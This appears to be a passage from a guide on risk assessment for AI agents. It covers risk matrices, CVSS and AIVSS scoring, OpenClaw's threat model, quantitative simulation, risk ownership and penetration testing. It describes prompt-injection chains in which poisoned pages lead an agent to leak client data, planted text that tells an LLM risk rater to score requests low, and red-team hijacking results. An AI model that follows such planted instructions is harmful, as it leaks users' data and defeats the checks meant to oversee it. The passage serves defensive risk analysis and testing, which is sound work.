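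Cox's most quoted result is that a matrix can do worse than random guessing. This can happen when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that likelier risks do less harm. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has both scales running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, and each risk's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 falls in the low cell and has a product of 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.1 and impact 0.65 falls in a medium cell, but its product is only 0.065. The matrix rates every medium risk on this line above every low one, although the low risk always has the larger product.

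Eight to Late overstates this result by presenting it as what happens whenever the correlation is negative. If likelihood and impact add up to 1.2 instead, the same matrix gets every comparison between a medium and a high risk right. An agent's operator will rarely know which case applies, but has some reason to expect a negative correlation, because organisations tend to put their best controls on the actions that could do the most harm.

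Cox also worked out which colour schemes make sense, given three conditions:

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a risk whose likelihood and impact both rise can't jump from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
- *Consistent colouring*: equally large risks get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

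If all three hold, the lowest-likelihood column and the lowest-impact row must be entirely green, and the column and row next to them can't contain any red. This is because the lowest band starts at zero, so a risk in the cell for the greatest impact and the lowest likelihood might be almost nil, and smaller than some risks in the green corner. For a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix with three colours, only one colouring satisfies all three.

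So a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band has to be rated green. Many security teams would reject that, as does an operator that keeps every risk with impact 5 in its register. This is reasonable if the operator distrusts its likelihood estimates or couldn't survive the loss. But then it is no longer ranking risks by expected loss, and it should record the criterion it uses instead.

Few organisations seem to check whether their scores measure anything. *Risk Management*, an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, reports on a review of published risk matrices from the oil industry. Most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells standing for smaller risks than some yellow ones. Many practitioners had simply taken the ranges from their company's best-practice documents.

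### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgments behind them, which is milder than the paper's reputation suggests. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, are biased or have an agenda. But Talbot still finds them very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the paper's only table of consequences is a poor example and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of the likelihood levels.

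Better descriptions of the levels help. In a comment under the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman describes a manned spaceflight programme that defines all five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms and has a risk board gather data on each active risk before placing it. This removes much of the ambiguity about which band a risk belongs in. Very different risks can still share a cell, though, and that part of Cox's argument doesn't depend on how well the levels are worded.

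Talbot's point about workshops seems right to methodical assessors for a different reason, which is that the disagreements are often more useful than the scores. If one person gives the leak from the research agent a likelihood of 1 and another gives it a 4, they may discover that only one of them knew that the agent keeps notes between tasks. A board that sees only the final "3" doesn't learn about the disagreement or what caused it.

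The best evidence on how much raters disagree comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software weaknesses a severity from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of vulnerability. When 59 of the users scored the same vulnerabilities again later, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most users knew about such problems and still found CVSS useful.

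CVSS has a detailed specification and years of training material. An operator scoring an agent's risks from 1 to 5 usually has a paragraph of guidance, so there is little reason to expect these scores to agree more closely than CVSS scores do. An operator can easily check agreement by having two people score the risk register separately and comparing the results.

Published CVSS scores also leave out the operator's circumstances. NIST's US National Vulnerability Database provides only base scores, which cover a vulnerability's innate characteristics. They don't reflect whether attackers are currently exploiting the vulnerability or how much a particular organisation would suffer. Much of an agent's risk depends on those circumstances.

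### The OpenClaw matrix

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and that can run commands on their computers. Its threat model is a good test case because the project published the whole thing, mistakes included. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), dated 4 February, describes 22 threats and rates 13 of them in a matrix. These four rows are the odd ones:

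| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious add-on harvests credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical |
| An attacker runs commands on the user's system | Medium | Critical | High |
| An attacker uses up credits or computing power | High | Medium | High |
| A malicious add-on evades moderation | High | Medium | Medium |

The same pair of likelihood and impact scores leads to two different results, so no formula or table that uses only those scores can produce both results. The raters either considered something they didn't record or made mistakes.

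OpenClaw's contributor guide makes it look more likely that the ratings are mistakes. It defines "critical" as full system compromise, or high likelihood with critical impact, and puts medium likelihood with critical impact under "high". An attacker who can run any command on a user's system has probably compromised it fully, so that row should be rated critical. Credential theft should be rated high unless the credentials give access to the whole system, so the two ratings appear to be swapped.

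Each threat also has its own entry with a residual risk rating, which matches the matrix for ten of the 13 threats shown there. The other three have higher ratings in their entries than in the matrix. Running commands is critical instead of high, while evading moderation and malicious updates to popular add-ons are high instead of medium. If the matrix shows residual risk, the two ratings should agree. If it shows inherent risk, the higher ratings would mean that existing controls made these three risks worse. Nine threats don't appear in the matrix, including manipulation of the arguments that the agent passes to its tools, which OpenClaw rates as a high residual risk.

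A later version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, is still labeled "1.0-draft" and has the same 13 rows with the same ratings, although several controls have changed. In February, the marketplace for add-ons, ClawHub, checked names and descriptions against a list of suspicious words and didn't look at the code. Now it scans the code, has an LLM review each add-on, and can send it to the malware scanner VirusTotal. OpenClaw raised its rating of the scanning from low to medium-high. An installed add-on still runs with all of the agent's privileges, so the impact of a malicious one may well be unchanged. But it should be at least somewhat harder to get one past moderation, and OpenClaw still rates the likelihood of that as "high".

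The threat model is still useful. Its descriptions of the threats are specific, and its recommendations, such as isolating add-ons from the agent's privileges, would make sense whatever the scores were. But the order of work is based on the ratings, which are the weakest part of the document.

### Rows that depend on each other

OpenClaw lists three attack chains, in which one threat leads to the next:

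1. An attacker publishes a malicious add-on, evades moderation, and harvests credentials.
2. An attacker injects a prompt, bypasses the approval step for commands, and runs commands.
3. An attacker poisons a web page, and the agent reads it, follows the instructions and sends data out.

In the add-on chain, publishing and harvesting have the top priority and evading moderation has the lowest priority in the matrix, but the attacker needs all three steps. A moderation system that caught every malicious add-on would stop the chain, yet someone working down the matrix would address moderation last. MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on OpenClaw as flows and used them to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. An assessor can't find these by reading rows one at a time.

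The likelihood of a chain with steps A, B and C is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

so the assessor has to decide what the likelihood in each row means. For the poisoned page, is "medium" the chance that data leaves the system in a given year, or the chance that it leaves once the agent has followed the page's instructions? These can differ by a factor of a hundred. OpenClaw's row for running commands describes the attack as prompt injection combined with a bypass of the approval step, which are two other rows in the same matrix. Anyone who adds up the rows will therefore count the same attack several times.

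Dependence also changes how large the losses in a bad year can be. Suppose a register has ten rows, each with a 10% chance of a loss in a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 65%, and ten losses in the same year are practically impossible. If all ten depend on the same weakness, such as a model that follows planted text, the chance of any loss may be only 10%, but then all ten happen together. The average is one loss per year in both cases. An operator that could absorb one loss but not ten needs to know which case it faces, and it can't learn this from the scores because they are the same in both.

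### Attackers who choose

Insurers can estimate how often pipes burst because pipes don't react to precautions. But attackers do react, because they can look at the defences or try a few approaches and then pick the one that works.

Suppose an attacker can plant text for the research agent on their own page, which works 30% of the time, or in a comment on an approved site, which works 20% of the time. A new control cuts the success rate of the attacker's own page to 5%. If attackers split their attempts evenly, the overall success rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the operator can report that it has halved the risk. But an attacker who uses whichever method works best will switch to comments, and their success rate will fall only from 30% to 20%. Attacks through comments become more likely, even though the control didn't change how often they succeed.

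The likelihood score for an attack therefore depends on the attacker's situation as much as on the agent's, and it can change when the operator treats a different risk.

This matters less for untargeted attacks. Someone who puts the same hidden line on thousands of pages hasn't singled out the research agent's operator, and past frequencies may be a fair guide to how often an agent will meet such pages. They are little use for predicting an attack by a competitor who wants one client's plans. It would help to put the two kinds of attack in separate rows and to state in the targeted row what the attacker knows. The operator can then assume that the targeted attack is attempted and estimate only whether it would succeed.

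### AIVSS

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, tries to adapt CVSS to agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. OWASP starts from the CVSS score of a weakness and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistent memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit exists (the default), and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

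One of OWASP's ten worked cases resembles the slanted reports that the research agent might produce. An attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the weakness is hard to exploit and the direct damage is small. The factors add up to 6.5, and there is no mitigation.

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

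AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08

This rounds to 7.1, just above the 7.0 threshold for "high". OWASP concludes that the deployment is the main source of the risk, and that the operator should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. That is sensible advice, and the list of factors is a useful reminder of what the operator could restrict.

The result is fragile because half a point on one of the ten factors decides its band. The case scores self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's rubric reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can only change their own prompts or configuration. With a 0.5, the factors add up to 6.0 and the result is 6.7, or "medium".

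OWASP warns users that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they shouldn't average them and should ignore differences within a band. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal scores. It also weights all ten factors equally, so an agent that acts without approval gets the same increase in score as one whose reasoning is hard to trace.

In OWASP's own ten cases, the uplift barely changes the order that CVSS gives, though OWASP expects it to "significantly reshuffle" that order. Apart from ties, only impersonation (CVSS 7.4) and cascading failures (7.1) change places. The main effect is to push the scores together near the top of the scale. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while the AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are critical.

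The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. Once the assessor declares the mitigations strong, even a score of 10 is multiplied by 0.67 and falls to 6.7, so every weakness is rated "medium" or lower. OWASP requires strong mitigations to be validated and enforceable, and calls 0.67 a provisional value that it will revise with data from real deployments. Until then, an operator that wants to get an agent past a release gate can greatly lower its scores by declaring the mitigations strong.

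### Ranges and simulation

Krisper would replace matrices altogether with quantities, ranges and simulation. Krisper's research group is developing a tool for this, which may help explain the preference. The best-known such approach in security is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It divides risk into how often losses happen and how large they are, and divides frequency into how often a threat acts and how likely it is to succeed. The assessor estimates a range for each factor instead of choosing a band.

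For the leak from the research agent, the inputs might be:

| Input | Range (90% confidence) | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with planted instructions that the agent meets in a year | 2–50 | 10 |
| Chance that such a page causes a leak | 0.1%–10% | 1% |
| Loss per leak | $50,000–$5 million | $500,000 |

A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and have lognormal distributions, which allow for occasional very high values, the median yearly loss is about $50,000, with a 90% range from roughly $1,300 to $1.9 million. The mean is about $570,000, more than ten times the median, because a few draws with very large losses account for most of it.

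That wide range shows how uncertain the operator is about the loss, which a score of 3 out of 5 hides. The operator can also use the ranges to decide what to find out. If testing narrowed the chance of a leak to between 0.5% and 2%, the range for the yearly loss would shrink to about $2,800 to $900,000. The operator can then plot the chance of losing more than any given amount, which Krisper calls a loss exceedance curve, and compare it with what management will tolerate.

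The three inputs are still guesses, even though the simulation's output can look like a measurement. Estimating the number of planted pages means predicting what attackers will do, with all the problems that involves. The inputs may also depend on each other, since an attacker who knows that the client's plans are valuable will try harder and more often. Treating the inputs as independent would then understate the worst outcomes.

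Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published a more elaborate method in December 2025. They work at SaferAI, an organisation focused on AI risk management, and have mainly applied the method to criminals and other attackers who use AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
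2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that show how capable AI models are.
5. Ask experts how much a model with given scores would change each estimate.
6. Combine everything by Monte Carlo simulation into a statement such as "an X% chance of more than $Y of damage in a year".

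Experts make the estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them, giving a most likely value and a confidence interval each time. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates make it easier to see where experts disagree and to discover that a model is wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and actual losses stay the same, the model needs revising, whereas a forecast that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

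The method estimates how much AI helps attackers, but an operator wants to know how exposed a particular agent is. An operator can still easily reuse the breakdown in step 2. They could also adapt step 3 by estimating the losses if an employee did the same research without an agent, and use the success rate of test attacks as an indicator in step 4.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check such models against. They compare their approach with aviation, where US regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. An operator with one research agent and six months of logs lacks aviation's long record of flights and accidents. For most rows in a register, a full model would also take far more effort than the risk justifies. Ranges are probably worth estimating for the few rows that determine whether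 the agent should run at all, and a rough ranking will do for the rest.

Murray and colleagues mention an intermediate option from other researchers, which uses bands with defined odds, each spanning orders of magnitude. This is as fast as using a matrix, but placing a risk in a band becomes a claim that could turn out to be false.

### Language models as risk raters

Since experts are scarce and slow, some teams have language models do the scoring. Murray and colleagues also explore this, after comparing the models' estimates with those of human experts. Others use the model's score directly to decide what an agent may do.

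Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose that an LLM score each action of an agent from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy or fairness, in each context that matters. The overall score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

γ = 100 × Σ *u*_d (Σ *p*_c|d × *s*_c,d) ÷ Σ *u*_d

Here *s* is the LLM's score for dimension d in context c, *p* is the weight of the context within that dimension, and *u* is the weight of the dimension. Under the sample thresholds, the system approves actions below 30 automatically, applies mitigations between 30 and 60, and sends anything above 60 to a person.

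An average can hide a high score on one dimension. Suppose the research agent wants to open an address that contains a client's name, and the LLM scores this 0.9 for privacy and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions. With equal weights, the average is 26 and the system approves the request. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread across the dimensions, which is high here, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review for actions with a low average but very uneven risk. An operator that copied only the sample thresholds would not do that review.

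Satta Chiris and Mishra note that LLMs can give different answers to questions with the same meaning, and they conclude that LLMs alone can't provide reliable or accountable risk evaluation in most contexts. AURA therefore asks a person when it detects uncertainty, but it won't do so when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the way averages can hide rare, severe losses. If one run in a thousand causes a loss of 500 units and the rest cause none, the average loss is 0.5, which looks harmless. The paper's system estimates the distribution of possible losses from the agent's next action, uses only the worst part of it, and gives the most weight to the most extreme outcomes. All the steps of a task share one risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones.

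With Llama 3 70B, the success rate of indirect injection attacks fell from 45.5% to about 14%. With Qwen2 72B it fell from 23.75% to 17.05%, hardly better than the 17.5% of the best competing defence. Both models are fairly old. The costs come partly from fixed rules, which check things like tool names and patterns that look like secrets, and partly from an LLM that rates each step. The attack rates measure how well this combination works as a defence, but not whether a step that the LLM rates as twice as costly really is.

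Only one study here asked experts to judge a model's risk assessment. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) gave a model 33 documents, including an earlier assessment of a railway system, and had it write a risk assessment of self-driving forestry machines. None of the 12 safety and security experts they interviewed found the result trustworthy. The numbers for potential damage and risk level seemed arbitrary to the experts, and the reasons for them were often missing or made no sense.

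The model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about what current models can do. The study also recorded opinions and didn't compare the model's scores with any known answer. A current model would write a more convincing rationale, but its likelihoods might not be any more accurate, because it would have no more information than the human experts about who is planning to attack the operator.

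Even so, ten of the 12 experts said they would use the tool to support their work. Nine thought it useful for criticising an assessment that a person had already written, for example by pointing out gaps in the protections. This is much safer than using a model to score risks, because a bad suggestion wastes a minute of the assessor's time, whereas a bad score may remove a risk from the list without anyone noticing.

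Rating requests while the agent is running creates another problem. To judge whether the research agent should open an address, an LLM has to read the address and some of what led up to it, which may include the attacker's text. The attacker could therefore use a planted page to tell the rater that the request is routine and deserves a low score. Such claims can't change the result of a fixed rule, such as a block on any address that contains a client's name, though an attacker may still find a way of writing the name that the rule doesn't match.

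## Who owns each risk?

The owner column of a risk register names the person who is accountable for a risk and has the authority to treat or accept it. In the research agent's register, the head of research owns the risk that a client's plans leak. If the column is blank, everyone may agree that a leak would be serious but assume someone else is handling it. A department's name is only slightly better, because it doesn't identify who decides whether to switch the agent off.

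### Risk owners, control owners and assessors

The *risk owner* decides whether the residual risk is tolerable. A *control owner* keeps a particular measure working. An *assessor* checks that the measures work and that the scores are still reasonable. For the leak, the operator could divide the work like this:

- The head of research accepts the risk, asks for more controls, or stops the agent.
- A software engineer maintains the check that lets the agent open only addresses from the search engine.
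- An office manager keeps client material out of the agent's memory.
- Someone from the security team plants a test page every quarter and reports what the agent did.

The engineer knows whether the address check works, but probably not what the plans are worth to the client or how the client would react to losing them. The head of research knows the client but couldn't tell from the code whether the check still works. If either of them did both jobs, they would have to guess at the part they don't know.

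The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, advises accepting a risk only when it is within the organisation's tolerance, and recommends that the departmental board sign off the appetite for AI risk. Its sample statements of appetite range from "averse" to "eager". On security, an organisation at the averse level has no tolerance for threats such as prompt injection that cause loss or damage. Hardly any operator whose agent reads the open web could meet that standard, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Under such a statement, a risk owner would have to cut the agent off from outside text or not run it at all.

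### Who can do what about a poisoned page

Several organisations usually supply the parts of an agent. The operator of the research agent might get its model from one company, its search tool from another, and its agent framework (the software that assembles the prompt and runs the tools) from a third. Each supplier can take some measures against a web page designed to extract a client's plans.

| Party | What it can change | What it can see | What it cannot promise |
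|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model resists planted instructions | Its own attack tests, and perhaps some of the operator's traffic | That the agent's memory holds nothing worth stealing |
| Framework maker | How the software labels outside text, checks addresses and keeps logs | Its own code and customers' bug reports | That the model will ignore a planted instruction, or that the operator will keep the safe settings |
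| Tool provider (the search company) | Which pages it returns and in what form | The agent's queries and the results | That a page is harmless, or will be the same when the agent opens it |
| Operator | What goes into memory, which tools and permissions the agent has, and whether it runs | Logs, memory, reports and its own tests | How the model will react to a page that nobody has tested |
| User | What the request reveals, and whether to use the report | The request and the finished report | That nothing leaked while the agent was working |

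The leak can happen even if every supplier keeps its promises. The developer might correctly report that the model resists 99% of planted instructions in its tests, and the search company might return exactly the pages that best match the query. Neither knows that a client's plans are in the agent's memory. The operator knows, or could find out, and can remove the plans or stop the agent. The risk owner therefore naturally belongs at the operator, even though other companies own some of the controls.

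An operator that buys a finished agent as a service can see and change much less. It may not have access to the prompt or the full logs, so its main way to limit risk is to choose what data it gives the agent.

A contract can move some of the cost to a supplier. The UK government calls this transference and describes it as shifting liability and responsibility to the third parties best placed to manage a risk. For example, the framework maker could agree to pay for any leak that a faulty address check causes. But a stranger would still have the client's plans, and the operator would have to prove that the check was at fault.

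### Owners who can't change the control

Suppose employees complain that the research agent can't follow a link from a news article to the original study. The engineer turns off the address check to fix this, and nobody tells the head of research. The register still lists the check as a control and gives the leak a likelihood of 2. At the next quarterly test, the agent sends a dummy note to the test page. The head of research asks to have the check turned back on, but the engineer works for the IT department, which schedules the job for next month.

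The owner didn't hear that the control had been removed and couldn't restore it, yet the row looked complete throughout, with a named owner, a control and a low score. The UK government asks two questions that are useful here: whether the people responsible for AI risk management have enough authority, staff and budget, and whether those responsible for the system have the authority to get the information they need to make changes.

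No risk owner will control everything, since nobody at the operator can retrain the model. But an owner probably needs the power to switch off the agent, or at least the tool that creates the risk. The head of research could then stop web access for a month instead of leaving the leak open. It also helps to record the model version and settings that the acceptance depends on, and to void the acceptance when any of them changes. The engineer would then need a new decision before removing the check.

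The end user is often the weakest choice of owner. One of the UK government's sample treatments for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on outputs at their own risk and must verify them, which it classes as transference. This might work for a wrong figure in a report on heat pumps, because an employee can look the figure up. But the leak happens in a web request made while the report is being produced, and the employee sees only the finished report, so telling them to verify it can't work.

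An operator could have the employee approve every web address, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns of consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts repeatedly until the victim approves one. Similarly, a user whose agent keeps asking for permission learns to click "allow" without reading, and the log then records a person's approval of a request that nobody really considered.

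### What official texts ask of operators

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance call explicit accountability an essential prerequisite for using agents. They want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors and harm clearly. Their advice on design is mainly for developers, but the advice on ownership and responsibility is in the parts on deployment and operation, which address vendors and operators together. Vendors and operators therefore still have to agree on who does what.

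In the appendix, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to include only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Yet they also write that complex models can behave in ways their creators didn't foresee, so nobody could approve an LLM if this advice were taken literally. A workable version would require the owner to understand what the component can access and what it could trigger.

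*Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance. It notes that they don't have the force of law but may influence what regulators come to expect. An operator that ignored them might therefore have to explain why after an incident.

The UK government lists eight roles for a risk management team: AI governance officers, senior leaders, data teams, AI practitioners, security staff, lawyers, experts in the business area, and end users. An identifiable AI governance officer should ideally lead the team, while senior leaders set the risk appetite. Owners of particular risks are not among the eight roles. They are recorded in the workbook that serves as a risk register, so a department could fill every role and still have risks in the register that nobody owns. A separate question covers whether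 somebody is ultimately accountable for the system and its outputs.

Singapore's national framework for agentic AI, from January 2026, makes human accountability one of its four main areas. This area covers how responsibilities are divided within an organisation and with outside suppliers.

The EU AI Act is binding law. It calls operators "deployers", and most of their duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used to choose among job applicants. An agent that writes about heat pumps is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if an employer used it to evaluate applicants. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally set to apply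 from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many systems to as late as December 2027, so an operator should check the date in the current text.

### Tracing an action to a person

Suppose the client's plans leak, and the log shows that an account called "reports" requested the attacker's address at 14:02. If three agents share the account, nobody can tell which one made the request. If the agent was using an employee's account, the log makes it look as if the employee sent the plans. But if the agent has its own account and the log records whose task it was doing, the head of research can find the task within minutes and see what else the agent sent.

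NIST recommends this last arrangement in the August post. Each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Instead, employees often give agents the employees' own passwords, or run agents on their computers with all of the employees' access rights. This undermines *non-repudiation*, which means having enough proof of who did something that the person can't credibly deny it. Long-lived keys are also a problem, because a key works for anyone who holds it and doesn't prove who that is. Standards such as OAuth 2.0 already let a person give software limited access without sharing a password, and NIST thinks many uses of agents can build on them.

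Some of this is still unsettled. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports that it received more than 600 formal responses, and draws on these comments in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

Agents that create sub-agents make tracing harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see these chains of delegation. The agencies also recommend running agents without write access to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't delete the record of what it did.

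Even a perfect identity system would only show which agent acted and for whom. A hijacked research agent still uses its own valid credentials, so the request to the attacker's site looks like any other. The employee named in the log may have only asked about heat pumps. To find the page that caused the leak, the operator also needs a copy of what the agent read.

Surveys suggest that many organisations are far from this. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association:

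- 43% of organizations rely on shared service accounts for agents.
- 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity.
- 68% can't reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs.

The note combines several vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, and the Alliance describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. Arkose Labs, which sells bot and fraud protection, ran a separate survey of 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026 and found that only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Security vendors benefit from alarming numbers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

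None of these figures measures how many agents lack a named owner. Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity company Hydden, comes closest in Stojan's article, saying that most enterprises can't say who created an agent or who authorised its access. Dargan gives no number and has a commercial interest in the claim, because Hydden sells a remedy. But an operator can easily produce its own figure by listing its running agents and counting those without a named owner.

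Tracing is even harder outside the organisation. Arkose Labs also reported that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. A website that the research agent visits therefore usually can't tell whose agent it is or whom to contact if it misbehaves.

### When the person who wants to launch scores the risk

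The head of research may own and score the risk while also wanting the agent running by June, which can affect the score even without dishonesty. Suppose a badly slanted report could cost the organisation more than £1 million, an impact the UK government rates as catastrophic, or 5. On its scale, a likelihood of 5% to 20% scores 2 and anything lower scores 1. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives a risk score of 10 if the head of research estimates the chance at 6%, but only 5 if the estimate is 4%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 4% from 6%, so someone who hopes to launch can choose the lower figure in good faith. The board will then not discuss the risk if it sees only those scoring 10 or more.

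One remedy is to have somebody else accept the risk, preferably someone who would have to deal with the consequences. For slanted reports, that could be the director who answers to clients. Another remedy is independent review. The UK government suggests that people outside the project team carry out tests, to counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy (the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been put into it). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges.

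An internal reviewer may be less independent than they appear on the organisation chart. Stojan cites a 2026 survey of 662 chief information security officers by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, in which 64% reported to IT leadership. The survey wasn't about AI, but if the IT department is rolling out the agents, many of these officers would be reviewing their boss's project.

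Teams that build agents can reasonably object that prompts, tools and models change often, and that waiting for a second signature each time could take longer than the change itself. Outside reviewers also know less about the system, and may know only what is on the diagram the builders drew, so a fully separate assessment could be both slower and worse. A reviewer who has to approve every small change may well start approving them without checking, like the user who keeps clicking "allow".

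Most of the benefit probably comes from having different people describe the risks and decide on them. The builders know the most, so they can write the rows and propose scores, while someone else questions the scores and accepts the most important risks. The board can reduce the delay by deciding in advance which risks the team may accept by itself. A report with "marmalade" in its title would then need no second signature, but a possible leak of client plans would. The UK government similarly says that teams without clear and measurable levels of risk appetite will keep running into blockers.

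A firm of four people may have nobody independent to ask. It can still note in each row of the register who made the estimate and whether that person had a stake in the launch, so that a client reading it later can take this into account.

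## What does penetration testing show that a register cannot?

A penetration test can demonstrate that an attack works, whereas a register only records somebody's judgement that it might. The operator authorises testers to try to break into the system within an agreed scope and time. When the target is an AI system, people often call this red teaming. If the testers extract a dummy client note from the research agent, they have shown that such a leak is possible.

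A test examines far fewer risks than a register, though. A register with 30 rows can include a supplier's bankruptcy and an employee who misreads a report, while two weeks of testing might cover three rows. The operator can use the register to choose those three. Good candidates have a high inherent impact and a low residual score that depends on a control nobody has tried to defeat. The leak of a client's plans is a good candidate because its residual likelihood of 2 depends on the address check working.

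### From scope to report

A test of the research agent could go like this:

1. The operator and the testers agree the scope in writing. The testers may plant text on websites they own, but may not touch the search company's servers or other people's sites.
2. They decide what the imagined attacker knows, and what counts as a success.
3. The operator sets up a copy of the agent with the same model version, tools and permissions, and puts a dummy note in its memory.
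4. The testers explore. They try an attack, look at what the agent did, and change the attack.
5. They choose the most promising attacks and run each one many times, counting successes and failures.
6. They report what each successful attack required, what it achieved, how often it worked, and whether anyone at the operator noticed.
7. The operator fixes what it can, and the testers try again with new attacks.

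The test's result depends heavily on what the testers know. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which participants could read the agent's conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess at much of this. But testers who also have to guess may spend most of their two weeks doing so, and the operator generally learns more by telling them how the agent and its defences work.

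Testers need to define success with the same care. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. To detect a leak from the research agent, the testers can check their own web server's log for a requested address containing the dummy note. A slanted report is harder to judge, so they should set a criterion beforehand, such as whether the report recommends the brand named in the planted text.

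A report should also state the denominator of each percentage. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and a reader who sees only one of these figures could easily get the wrong impression.

### What the large tests found

In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much a test result depends on the choice of attacks. It describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated e-mail, files, travel bookings and bank accounts.

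The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, and tested them on other tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Because the test tasks were held back, the higher rate can't be due only to tuning the attack to them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

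CAISI also tried five harmful actions 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which can't be seen from the average alone.

Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments and caused more than 60,000 policy violations. Counted per session, attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this isn't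 a controlled comparison, but attacks through outside material are the kind that matter for the research agent.

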